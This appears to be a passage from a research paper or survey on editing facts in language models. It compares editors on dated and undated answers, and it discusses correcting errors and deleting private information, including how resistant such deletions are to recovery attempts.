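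Later layers do use the date, so their editor, PRISM Edit, searches for one value vector that those layers can read in both ways. Its loss is

L = L_new + 2L_old + 2L_undated + Ω

The first two terms reward the new answer when the prompt has a new date and the old answer when it has an old date. L_undated rewards the new answer when the prompt has no date, and Ω limits side effects. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for 1,000 real changes, such as people changing employers.

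| Editor | New answer, dated | New answer, undated | Old answer, dated | Both dated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 2.9 |
| MEMIT | 11.9 | 14.9 | 13.4 | 4.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.6 | 34.1 | 49.6 | 19.4 |
| PRISM Edit | 59.2 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 37.4 |

MEMIT and AlphaEdit received the old and new facts as two separate edits, which may have interfered with each other. The unedited model gave the old answer only 15.7% of the time, so PRISM Edit must have added many of the old answers rather than preserved them. The results show that old and new answers can coexist usefully in one model, but they don't show that the old knowledge remaining after an ordinary edit coexists usefully with the new.

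When an edit updates a fact, finding the old answer in the hidden states isn't a problem in itself. The edit has failed if the model still gives that answer when asked about the present, and it has done unnecessary damage if the model can no longer give it when asked about the past.

### Correcting an error

An error was never true, so there is less reason to keep it than to keep an outdated fact. The model may still need to recognise the error, for example to explain that many people believe it. Keeping it becomes harmful when the model continues to draw conclusions from it.

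Suppose a model has learned the wrong maximum dose for a drug, and an edit corrects the error. If the model states the new limit but still uses the old one to plan a week's treatment, the correction has failed where it matters most. Testing the model with paraphrases of "What is the maximum dose?" wouldn't reveal this. The multi-step experiments on GPT-J suggest this could happen, since the model kept using the original answer when the edited fact came at the end of a question.

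Reasoning tests can be hard to design because it isn't always clear what else should change after an edit. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues point out that if the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, many other addresses would be possible. They avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on artificial text and comparing it with a Bayesian model, which gave exact probabilities for related facts. Edits still generalised poorly to those facts. CounterFact uses false targets whose consequences are hard to agree on, whereas a good test of real corrections would start with errors that the model actually makes and use consequences that experts can agree on.

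### Deleting private information

An edit meant to delete someone's address fails if the address remains in the model's hidden states. An attacker only needs to read the address, so it doesn't matter whether the model represents it as current, outdated or false, or whether the model confidently gives a different address and reasons from it consistently. If anyone can download the weights, the edit has to withstand attempts to recover the address with lenses, probes, reversal of the edit and retraining. The recovery rates reported earlier show that ordinary edits often don't.

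Keeping the weights private rules out many of these attacks, but an attacker can still reword the prompt or add a prefix of ordinary text. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach, not removing it. It is difficult to measure how hard the information is to reach, because a model can resist every known attack and fail against the next one. A developer who has tested a deletion can report which attacks failed, how many guesses each attack was allowed, and how often the same attacks succeeded on a model that never had the information. Those results would support a claim that the address is hard to recover, but would not show that the model no longer contains it.
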